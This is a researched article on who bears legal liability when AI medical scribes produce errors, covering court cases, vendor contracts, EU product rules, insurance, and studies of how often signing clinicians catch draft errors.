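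The clinic would answer that it required doctors to review and sign every note, but that defense depends on how well they reviewed them. If the clinic's own logs showed thousands of notes signed within seconds, it had good reason to know that its main safeguard wasn't working. Few organizations can be sure that this safeguard works. At the University of California, San Francisco, where 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, no technical mechanism ensures that they read a note before signing it, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026).

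### The transcription contractor: Juno v. Thomas Hospital

Courts have already dealt with a case in which human transcribers got an insulin dose wrong. On March 18, 2008, Thomas Hospital in Alabama discharged Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, after treating a blocked dialysis port. Her doctor dictated a discharge summary listing 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin. The hospital's transcription company, Precyse Solutions, had passed the work to two subcontractors in India, and the summary came back listing 80 units. Staff at a rehabilitation facility gave her that dose the next day. She never regained consciousness and died on March 27.

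*Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013) describes how a patient's fatal dose came from a summary that her doctor had neither reviewed nor signed. The original medication forms were unavailable because the records department was scanning them, so a nurse copied the dose from the summary onto an admission order that carried the doctor's signature. Staff at the rehabilitation facility received what looked like a valid order, but the doctor had never confirmed the dose.

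Juno's family sued the hospital, Precyse and both subcontractors. They claimed the defendants had transcribed the dictation negligently, failed to catch the error, and failed to train and supervise the transcriptionist. They also argued that the hospital had broken its own procedures by preparing orders from an unreviewed document. One subcontractor settled shortly before the verdict. In December 2012, the jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded $140 million. That was double what the family's lawyer had recommended, according to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*.

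The size of the award is a poor guide to what an AI scribe error would cost elsewhere. Alabama allows only punitive damages for wrongful death, so the jury was deciding how severely to punish the defendants, not how much the family had lost. Evidence for a severe punishment included the hospital's saving of two cents per line from allowing overseas transcription, which would be $2 on a 100-line summary. PR Newswire's *Jury Holds Hospital & Transcription Company Responsible for Fatal Medication Error* (2012), a release from the family's law firm, adds that Precyse employees in the United States had criticized the quality of the overseas work. The company replaced them with overseas reviewers. AP's *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reported that a hospital administrator called the verdict excessive.

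The case shows that a transcription contractor can be liable to a patient it has no contract with, though a jury verdict doesn't bind other courts. The patient must prove that the contractor was careless and that its mistake caused the injury. The missing signature hurt the hospital because its staff had relied on a document nobody had approved. It probably protected the doctor, whom the family did not sue. If he had signed the summary without noticing the 80, every other defendant would have had a reason to blame him.

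AI scribes have made outside contractors less common. Gerke and Simon (2025) write in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* that early versions usually sent the recording, transcript and note to an outside company for a person to review. Newer products send the draft straight to the clinician. This saves time and money, but it removes a reviewer who might have caught the error and whose company the patient could have sued.

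### Court reporters after Antoine

A wrong transcript is less likely than a wrong medical note to injure anyone physically, but it can cause someone to lose a case. Court reporters once argued that nobody could ever sue them over their official work, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993, published by FindLaw).

Antoine was convicted of bank robbery in March 1986 and needed a transcript of the two-day trial for his appeal. A court ordered the reporter, Ruggenberg, to deliver it by May 29. More than two years later, she explained that she had lost many of her notes. Another reporter put together a partial transcript, and Antoine's appeal was not heard until four years after his conviction. He sued Ruggenberg and the firm that had hired her. The lower courts dismissed his federal claim, holding that reporters had absolute immunity,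 the complete protection from damages suits that judges have for their judicial decisions.

Justice Stevens wrote that judges have absolute immunity because they must use their own judgment without fear of being sued. Federal law requires court reporters to record everything verbatim, which leaves them no such discretion. He acknowledged that the work takes skill, but wrote that difficulty alone does not make a job like a judge's. The National Court Reporters Association had filed a brief supporting immunity. Ruggenberg's side also warned of a flood of lawsuits, but the Court noted that such suits seemed rare even where reporters had no absolute immunity.

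The ruling removed a defense but did not decide whether Ruggenberg was liable, and it concerned a missing transcript rather than an inaccurate one. Still, the reasoning applies at least as well to a reporter who certifies a machine's draft, since checking words against a recording involves no more discretion than taking them down. If that reporter were sued over an error in the transcript, her certificate would be evidence against her.

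The main obstacle would be proving that the error made a difference. In Antoine's own criminal case, a judge later found that the poor transcript and the long delay had not prejudiced his appeal. A party to a civil case whose transcript had "did" in place of "didn't" would have to show that the right word would have changed the result. If they found the error in time, they could have it corrected and would lose only the cost of the correction.

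### The software vendor

The patient in the insulin case could also sue the company that made the scribe. American product liability law generally lets an injured person recover for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. She would have to show that the product had an unsafe design or inadequate warnings and that this caused her injury. Courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. If it doesn't, she would have to prove negligence, for example that the company failed to test how accurately the scribe transcribed spoken numbers.

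One misheard number is weak evidence that the software is defective, since no speech recognition is perfect. A patient suing the vendor would have a stronger case if she showed that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, such as one that highlighted every dose and played back the matching audio. Proving this takes expert witnesses and access to the vendor's records. Lawton and colleagues call product claims notoriously difficult and expensive compared with ordinary negligence claims, which is why patients tend to sue the clinician and the employer instead.

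The doctor's signature is the vendor's best defense. The vendor would say that it sold a drafting tool, told doctors to check the drafts, and could not have known that this patient took 15 units. American courts often let drug and device makers meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, and a scribe vendor could argue for the same treatment. The patient would answer that a warning doesn't excuse a design that the vendor could easily have made safer. She could also argue that the vendor should have expected doctors to read the drafts quickly, because it advertised the product as a way to save them time.

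Courts have given little guidance on who pays. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers. Gerke et al. (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, point out that without FDA regulation, others must ensure that AI scribes are safe. Some makers of regulated devices argue that FDA authorization blocks injury claims under state law, but a vendor that never sought authorization cannot use that argument.

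If the vendor has deleted the recording, little evidence may also remain of what the doctor said. Even if the recording still exists, patients may have trouble getting it. A Washington state judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to ambient recordings and compared the audio to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient who has sued can usually demand relevant evidence from the other side, but she may need the recording before then to find out whether she has a case.

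### The new European rules

Patients in the European Union will soon find it easier to sue the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that Lawton and colleagues criticize as predating the digital age. Under the British law based on that directive, software supplied without hardware appears not to be a product, and courts don't consider later updates when deciding whether a product was defective.

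The new directive expressly includes software, even if customers use it over the internet. The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the patient has shown that her claim is likely to be right. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or representative there.

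Two other provisions weaken the protection that vendors get from a doctor's signature. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it can't pay her less because someone else's mistake contributed to the injury. If the scribe in the insulin case was defective, the vendor would owe the patient full compensation even though the doctor had signed the note. It could then try to recover some of that from the clinic under national law.

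A vendor's strongest argument may be that the error was in the information, not the software. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive does not treat information as a product either. A vendor could say that "50 units" is also just wrong information. The patient would reply that the scribe produced the mistake, while the newspaper only carried it. Her argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

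AI scribes already on the market before the deadline generally stay under the old rules. A major update may count as a new product, so updating a scribe for existing customers could bring some vendors under the new directive. The directive does not apply in England.

### Contracts that return the cost to the signer

Vendors try to settle liability in advance through their contracts. According to Medical Economics, most AI scribe contracts require the physician to sign off on all output and include broad disclaimers of liability. ClinicallyAI's *Terms of Service* require the customer to make sure that a licensed clinician reviews, verifies and approves the output before it goes into a patient's record. The clinician who finalizes a document is then "solely responsible" for its accuracy and completeness. ScribeBerry excludes its own liability for losses and has users agree to indemnify it,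 which means covering its losses if someone else sues it.

The patient never agreed to the contract between the clinic and the vendor, so it does not stop her from suing the vendor. It mainly decides who ends up paying if she wins. Suppose a jury awards her $1 million and finds the vendor 40% responsible, so the vendor owes $400,000. If the clinic has signed a broad indemnity clause and a court enforces it, the vendor can recover that $400,000 from the clinic.

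A cap on damages limits what the clinic can recover from the vendor, and software companies often set it at one year's fees. A practice that pays $100 a month for each clinician, roughly the price Medical Economics gives for a mid-range scribe, could then recover at most $1,200 per clinician, however large the patient's award.

Large health systems can bargain for better terms. In a policy brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, Mello and Guha (2024) recommend careful negotiation of licensing agreements as an important way for healthcare organizations to reduce their liability risk. A solo doctor who clicks "I agree" has no chance to negotiate. It is also hard to tell what terms are normal, because indemnification clauses are confidential and specific to each vendor and customer (*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*). But Foley & Lardner's *HIPAA Compliance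 Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* reports that the firm's lawyers have seen contracts that essentially eliminate the vendor's liability.

*Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), written by a physician, suggests that doctors take ten minutes to skip past the vendor's licensing terms, read the disclaimers, and assume they are responsible for anything the vendor says it is not. This overstates the law, since the patient can still sue the vendor and a court may refuse to enforce an extreme clause, but it is quite an accurate guide to what the vendor will argue.

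### What malpractice insurance covers

When a doctor loses a malpractice case, an insurer usually pays. A standard policy covers negligence in professional services, and a doctor who carelessly signs an AI draft is negligent in much the same way as one who carelessly signs a typist's draft. Unless the policy excludes AI, the insurer would probably have to cover the insulin case.

So far, malpractice insurers have mostly given advice about AI scribes. TMLT warns that signing without reviewing the notes could increase a doctor's liability risk. The Doctors Company's *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians* (2026) divides the work between the organization and the practitioner, and the insurer says its guidelines "are not rules." A doctor who ignores them does not lose coverage for that reason alone. But if she states on an insurance application that she reviews every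 AI note and the logs show that she doesn't, the insurer may try to cancel the policy or refuse to pay.

Outside medicine, insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover accidents such as a visitor's fall and usually leave out professional mistakes, so the change matters little for a signed note. But a similarly worded exclusion in a malpractice policy could leave a doctor fully responsible for a note with no insurance for it.

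Indemnity clauses can also create a gap in insurance coverage. Many liability policies exclude obligations that the policyholder takes on only by contract. If a clinic owes its vendor $400,000 because of an indemnity clause and not its own negligence, the clinic's insurer may refuse to pay that amount.

### Consent statements in Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

Patients' lawsuits over AI scribes are mainly about being recorded without permission, but one also concerns false statements in medical notes. Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in a proposed class action on November 26, 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) summarizes the complaint. Saucedo says he didn't know that a July appointment had been recorded until he read his notes. According to the complaint, the Abridge software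 automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented," even when neither had happened.

These are allegations, and Sharp declined to comment on them. eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the case was still open in April 2026 and that Abridge publishes scripts for clinicians to use when asking for consent.

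If the allegations are true, the clinicians' signatures made things worse. A doctor may not remember whether she said 15 units or 50, but she should know whether she asks her patients for permission to record them. Readers also tend to skip a false consent statement, because the same sentence appears in every note. The recording could help show whether anyone asked, if the doctor started it before asking, but Sharp allegedly told Saucedo that the vendor kept the audio for about 30 days.

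Saucedo does not have to prove injury from the recording the way a malpractice plaintiff would. California's privacy law may provide $5,000 per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025). The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At one violation each, that would be $500 million, although court awards and settlements rarely reach the maximum. The law firm advises businesses to turn off any feature that fills in consent automatically and to have a person confirm consent.

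Patients have since brought similar cases, including *Washington v. Sutter Health* (2026), against two other California health systems. Vendors have used contracts to protect themselves here too. An older version of Abridge's *Clinician Terms of Use Agreement* makes the clinician "solely responsible" for any consent needed to record patients. PointClickCare's *Addendum to MSA Ambient Scribe Services* (2026) gives that job to the customer. Those terms are reasonable when only the clinician can ask the patient, but they are much harder to defend if the vendor's software wrote that the patient had consented.

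### The signer as a liability sink

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

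Lawton and colleagues apply this idea to medicine and call the clinician a "liability sink," after the heat sink that draws heat away from a machine. They mainly discuss software that recommends treatments. The clinician did not choose the software, can't see how it reaches its recommendations, and may not know that it works less well for some groups of patients. But the law makes her the easiest person to sue. They compare her to the driver of a Tesla whose Autopilot switches off less than a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in charge but too late to prevent it.

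Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors* quotes Shefali Patil, a management professor, as saying that AI was "shifting liability onto physicians." The KevinMD essayist, a former independent medical examiner, argues that a real reviewer needs the records, enough time to compare them, and the authority to decide. A doctor who gets a finished note and a "Sign" button lacks these conditions but is still liable as a reviewer.

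The objection is weaker for scribes than for software that recommends treatments. A doctor may be unable to tell why a program suggested insulin, but she does not have to understand a language model to know that she said 15 units and not 50. She heard the conversation, knows the patient, and can correct the draft in a few seconds, while the vendor cannot tell which dose is right for this patient. Economists who study law often favor placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm with the least effort and expense, and for a wrong number in a fresh note that is usually the doctor. If she were not liable for her mistakes, she would also have less reason to check the draft. Lawton and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that clinicians should be more comfortable with liability for decisions where they have "genuine understanding and agency."

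This advantage fades with her memory of the visit. If she signs days later and the audio is gone, she may know little more than the vendor does. Her employer decides how many patients she sees and how much time she has for notes, so it makes sense for the employer to pay for errors caused by rushing her. The vendor is best placed to find mistakes that recur across thousands of clinics. A doctor who corrects a wrong "fifty" fixes one note, but the vendor could compare drafts with signed notes, find that its software often confuses the two numbers, and correct the problem for everyone.

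American law already allows this division of responsibility, because a patient can sue all three and a jury can split the blame. A physician quoted in the AMA's *Using health AI in the exam room* says that "100% of the responsibility" is on the doctor who signs. That is sensible advice for a doctor about to sign, but it doesn't describe the law accurately. In practice, the doctor's share tends toward 100% because suing her takes less evidence than suing the vendor, and because her clinic may have agreed to pay the vendor's share.

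## What signers catch and what they miss

The rules on signing, and the contracts that shift liability to the signer, are based on the assumption that a person who reviews an AI draft will catch its mistakes. Testing this assumption requires knowing how many errors the drafts contain and how many remain after someone signs. Researchers have counted errors in drafts many times, with very different results. For AI scribes, they have hardly measured how many errors remain after signing, and most of the evidence about signers concerns how much they edit.

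### Errors in the drafts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, made one of the most detailed counts so far. They build commercial evaluation tools at Composo, so they have an interest in persuading buyers that AI scribes need evaluating. They have published their prompts and findings, so others can repeat the work.

The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

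A language model searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, under instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained. Several often described the same mistake, and the researchers estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors. At least one finding remained in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings from a random sample, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 from another.

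The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could stop a doctor from giving aspirin to someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Other notes recorded a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it, or listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them.

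Some of these errors would be rarer in a hospital. The scribes had no access to patient records, so when a name was inaudible they sometimes invented one. One note called the patient "Gemzar," which is a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a verified error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues did not count errors in notes that doctors wrote for the same consultations, so their figure can't show whether AI scribes do worse than people. Reddy, Gunnink and colleagues (2026) compared the two in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, giving five standardized primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored the human notes higher in every category. The categories included thoroughness, organization and usefulness, according to Sorin and Klang (2026) in *AI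 Scribe Safety*.

The raters used a modified version of an unreliable scale. In a 2017 study of emergency department notes, two people scoring the same note with the original scale hardly agreed. Inconsistent scoring is unlikely to explain why the human notes scored higher in every category, but a quality score doesn't measure how many errors a note contains. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) rated the notes from all six products it tested as good to excellent, but found that none was consistently free of errors. Signers will therefore often be looking for one mistake in an otherwise good note.

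Doctors who rated their own drafts reported similar problems. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The physicians rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit, and reported omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%. In 9.3%, some of which also had an omission or fabrication, the software had misattributed or wrongly included something that people did say.

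Most of these errors were minor. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained one that the physician thought could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when aspirin was never part of the plan. At that rate, about one in every twenty drafts a doctor reviews would contain such an error.

### One set of notes, several error rates

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their count depended on the standard of review. They had the stricter of their two models judge the 1,295 proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, using the same transcripts but a more lenient instruction. The model was now to keep any proposed error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

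| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could therefore have an error rate of 28% under the strict instruction or 97% under the lenient one, and neither is the true rate. The strict instruction counts only errors that are hard to dispute. The lenient one is closer to what a doctor is supposed to do before signing, and its result suggests that almost every draft has something she might want to change.

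Clinicians may lean toward the lenient view. The two who checked the findings also saw 13 proposed errors that the strict review had rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. However, between them they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with anything flagged.

NHS England's guidance, updated in July 2026, requires organizations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. A supplier could honestly report a very low or very high rate depending on who counted and what they counted as an error, so a buyer needs to know those details too.

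### How much signers change

Doctors change 9% of the words in an AI draft and sign about one note in seven unchanged, according to an often repeated finding. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, treats these figures as evidence of fading vigilance. They come from the UC Davis pilot, where the AI scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the 7,545 notes. The vendor divided the number of words a physician added, deleted or replaced by the length of the finished note. The median was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits.

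One physician in the pilot changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%. All the physicians had volunteered, and nearly all of the 960 notes came from family practice and internal medicine because technical problems kept the vendor from supplying the rest. The figures come from one early pilot and don't establish a national rate.

These figures are also consistent with careful checking. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. If the 960 notes were of similar quality, all 143 unedited ones could have been correct as drafted. The physicians seem to have edited many more notes than they found fault with, perhaps to suit their own style or add something.

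Other studies suggest that few clinicians accept every draft unchanged. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with finished notes at the University of California, Irvine, in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. They grouped 207 clinicians by how much of the everyday and medical vocabulary each changed. Most (175) were moderate editors, 28 were heavy editors, and only four changed none of the measured terms in any section.

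That measure depends on a dictionary of terms, so it doesn't show whether an edit mattered. A clinician who corrected "50 units" to "15 units" would probably appear to have changed nothing, while one who replaced "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" would count as an editor even if she had left a wrong dose in the note.

Physicians seem to edit AI-written notes less as they gain experience with the tool. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed 1,868 physicians in a large hospital network that was introducing Abridge's scribe. Physicians accepted 80 to 90% of the AI's text unchanged, and the share rose during their first year with the scribe. The economists call this "deepening reliance" and think the physicians were learning to work well with the tool. The share may have risen because physicians learned to speak in ways the software handles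 better, because the software improved, or because physicians started checking less.

The 80 to 90% acceptance rate covers only the text in drafts that physicians had already decided were worth using, and they kept the AI's note in only about 29% of sessions. Rejecting a bad draft is also a form of review, but a study of edits to the remaining drafts doesn't measure it.

Edits also don't always correct mistakes. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analyzed 30,000 encounters from a deployed scribe and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change with no basis in the software's input. For example, a doctor might add a test result that nobody mentioned during the visit. The draft would be incomplete, but the scribe would not have made a mistake. This distinction between incomplete drafts and scribe errors seems sound, though most of the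 researchers have ties to Abridge, which would benefit from it.

Doctors also adjust how certain a note sounds. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked at reworded passages in 62,811 note sections. Clinicians added words such as "likely" or "possible" to 4,803 sections that had none in those passages, and removed them entirely from 3,135. A doctor who changes "has pneumonia" to "likely has pneumonia" has read the sentence and thought about it, whether she is correcting an overconfident draft or recording a doubt she never said aloud.

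### What an unedited note means

A doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it is correct or because they didn't read it, and the editing record doesn't show which. If two doctors each leave 15 of 100 drafts unchanged, one may have read all 15 closely and found nothing wrong, while the other never scrolled past the first line. An edit doesn't show that the doctor checked the whole note either, because a doctor who fixes a typing error in the patient's history may not have looked at the medication list.

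Except in extreme cases, system logs can't show whether a signer read the document. Two seconds is too short to read a full page, but a doctor who had a note open for three minutes may have been on the phone.

To find out what signers catch, researchers would need drafts with known errors and the versions doctors signed. Fox and colleagues suggest running this experiment with their own notes, at doctors' normal working speed. They infer that fluent errors survive review, but they did not measure signing themselves.

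In a 2026 preprint, Bergman and colleagues, who all work for a scribe vendor, evaluated their own company's product. Clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of the product's notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes.

It was probably not always right, because even experts disagree about what counts as an error. In another 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only fair. Some apparent misses may therefore be points that the signer saw and decided to leave.

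### Errors before and after signature in 2018

Li Zhou, Blackley and colleagues measured errors before and after signing for an older technology, speech recognition software. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents* (2018), they followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated. The software's text had 7.4 errors per 100 words. This fell to 0.4 after a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and to 0.3 after the doctor reviewed and signed it.

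The transcriptionist made nearly all of the corrections. The doctor removed roughly a quarter of the remaining errors, though this is a loose estimate because the figures are rounded. Few errors were left by then, and one trained reader had already missed them, so they were presumably hard to catch.

Speech recognition has improved since 2018, but most transcriptionists are gone, so doctors now have to do that job as well as their own. They are also checking a summary in the software's wording, while doctors in 2018 were checking their own words.

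The 2018 figures therefore can't be used to predict how many errors remain in signed AI notes. They also measure errors per word, while most studies of AI scribes measure the share of notes with an error. But they suggest that a doctor's signature was a fairly weak check on errors, even when the doctor had dictated the note and a professional had already edited it.

### Review by a doctor who was not there

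A reviewer can also make a draft worse. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients by text message and drafts a note with a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A physician has to approve the note before the patient sees any advice. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. The reviewing physicians could read the whole conversation and edit every part of the note, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

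Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. In 93.3% of the scenarios, the edits did not improve the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. The notes did not become clearly more accurate or readable. Yet the reviewers who had edited the notes thought, on average, that 40% of the sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically.

Review helped somewhat more when people, rather than the AI, had done the interviews. Edits improved the diagnosis in about 7% of the AI's cases, compared with about 17% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 20% for less experienced physicians. The AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so reviewers had fewer errors to fix and more good diagnoses that an edit could make worse. As drafts improve, reviewers also need to be better for their edits to help on balance.

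The reviewers in this study were second-guessing a diagnosis, not checking an AI scribe's work, and they had never met the patient. A doctor who signs a scribe's draft heard the conversation and is checking whether the note matches it. The results apply better to a supervising physician who signs for a visit she did not attend, because she too has only the document to go on.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than fabrications

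A fabrication is visible in the text, so the doctor only has to recognize that it is false. Some are so obvious that anyone who reads the note will correct them. Slides from a National Academies workshop in April 2026, published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, include an AI note about a patient who had no pain when lifting her leg. The AI added that she had none while getting on and off a bus, a kayak, a yacht, a barge and a tugboat.

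An omission leaves nothing on the page for the signer to notice. Suppose the patient with diabetes also mentioned that her blood sugar had twice dropped too low during the night. If the draft gives her dose as 50 units, the doctor has a number to check against her memory of the visit. If the draft leaves out the low blood sugar, the doctor sees a paragraph about diabetes with nothing wrong in it and has to recall that part of the conversation unprompted, possibly after seeing a dozen other patients.

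Knowing the patient can make omissions harder to notice. One of the scribes in the Fox study repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had stated. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note listed only the advice and not the reason for it. The clinician may not notice that the diagnosis is missing, because she already knows why she gave the advice, while the next doctor to read the note may notice but can't supply it.

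Omissions are also harder to define, because a reviewer must decide whether each missing fact belonged in the note. Fox and colleagues' strict review confirmed 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions. The team examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that in ten of them the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor might still consider an allergy omitted if it was missing from the allergy section.

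This helps explain why published studies disagree so much. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors in the Fox study, but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits where people decided what each note should have contained. The earlier figures may better reflect what matters to the next doctor, who can't use a fact that is missing from the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the Fox study, tested AI models as checkers and found that they also have difficulty with missing facts.

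Some fabrications are harder to spot than the tugboat. An invented examination in the note of a telephone call looks like a real one, and an invented date makes a note look more careful. A doctor who reads only for things that seem odd will miss both. She is more likely to catch them if she checks specific items against her memory, such as whether she examined the patient at all.

### Automation bias

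Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to Bala, Australia's national safety commission warned in its 2025 guidance that clinicians are susceptible to it when they assume a scribe's output is accurate and complete. After reading fifty good drafts in a row, even a diligent doctor has learned that checking the next one will probably turn up nothing.

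Better software can therefore produce less improvement than expected. The number of errors that reach the record depends on the signer as well as the draft:

errors signed = errors in drafts × share of errors the signer misses

Suppose that 10% of an AI scribe's drafts contain a serious error and the doctor misses one in five of them. Then 2% of her signed notes have a serious error. An update halves the draft error rate to 5%, but she comes to trust the software and now misses half of the errors, so the rate in her signed notes rises to 2.5%. A real doctor's attention might fall by much less than in this invented example, but a vendor still can't prove that patients are safer just by showing that its drafts have improved.

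Lee, an emergency physician and health technology consultant, describes the human in the loop as a physician "reviewing in 5 seconds, managing 5 other things." This description is an illustration, not a measurement. The evidence that AI scribes cause automation bias is still indirect. Physicians in the Aslim study accepted more of the text as they gained experience, which could reflect either automation bias or successful learning.

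Longer notes add to the problem because they give the signer more to check. At the same workshop, Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, reported that the average progress note had grown by about 5%, to 5,961 characters. She compared two of her notes on the patient's history. The one from before she used a scribe was three short lines, while the later one ran to several paragraphs and included the patient's travels and a discolored toenail.

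Yazdany does not use the scribe for her assessment and plan, the part of the note where a doctor explains her reasoning, because she thinks a case through by writing it. This avoids automation bias in the section where an error may matter most, but she gives up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

### Signed errors in later records

An error that gets past the signer can spread. Sorin and Klang point out that other clinicians read a signed note, copy parts of it into later notes and summarize it in referrals. The note may also feed into billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools. If a scribe leaves out a patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. If the note has the wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it.

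Yazdany gave an example from her own clinic. One of her patients was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and they decided to stop it. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If she had signed the note without noticing the error, a colleague renewing the prescription would have had a specialist's written instruction to keep giving the drug.

Errors spread through medical records long before AI. Fox and colleagues cite 2010 research that found that 54 to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated text from earlier notes. But AI scribes can repeat errors without anyone choosing to copy them. The Abridge product in the Aslim study uses earlier notes and existing diagnoses when it drafts a new note. A false diagnosis that a doctor signs in March could therefore reappear in the draft of the same patient's June note.

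The June error would be harder to catch. If the doctor doubts it and looks back at the March note, she finds the same diagnosis above her own signature. Lee calls this "laundered history," because software treats the earlier error as an established fact. The two notes appear to confirm the diagnosis independently, but the June note took it from the March one.

Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to what happens afterwards, checking whether anyone corrected each error and whether it affected the patient's care. Such a study would also help estimate the risk of injury from an unread note, which courts and insurers currently have to guess.

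### Errors that patients found

Patients can also read their records, and some find errors the signer missed. Healthwatch England, a statutory body that represents patients, began researching AI scribes after people told its local branches that the tools were causing errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and asked the public to share their experiences.

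*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several cases. An AI scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A summary left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

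In the most serious case, a scan had found "null demyelination," meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the "null," and the hospital told the patient that she had the damage. She worked for the health service and queried the result, which the hospital then corrected, according to a Guardian report reposted under the heading *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026). A patient without her training might have believed the diagnosis.

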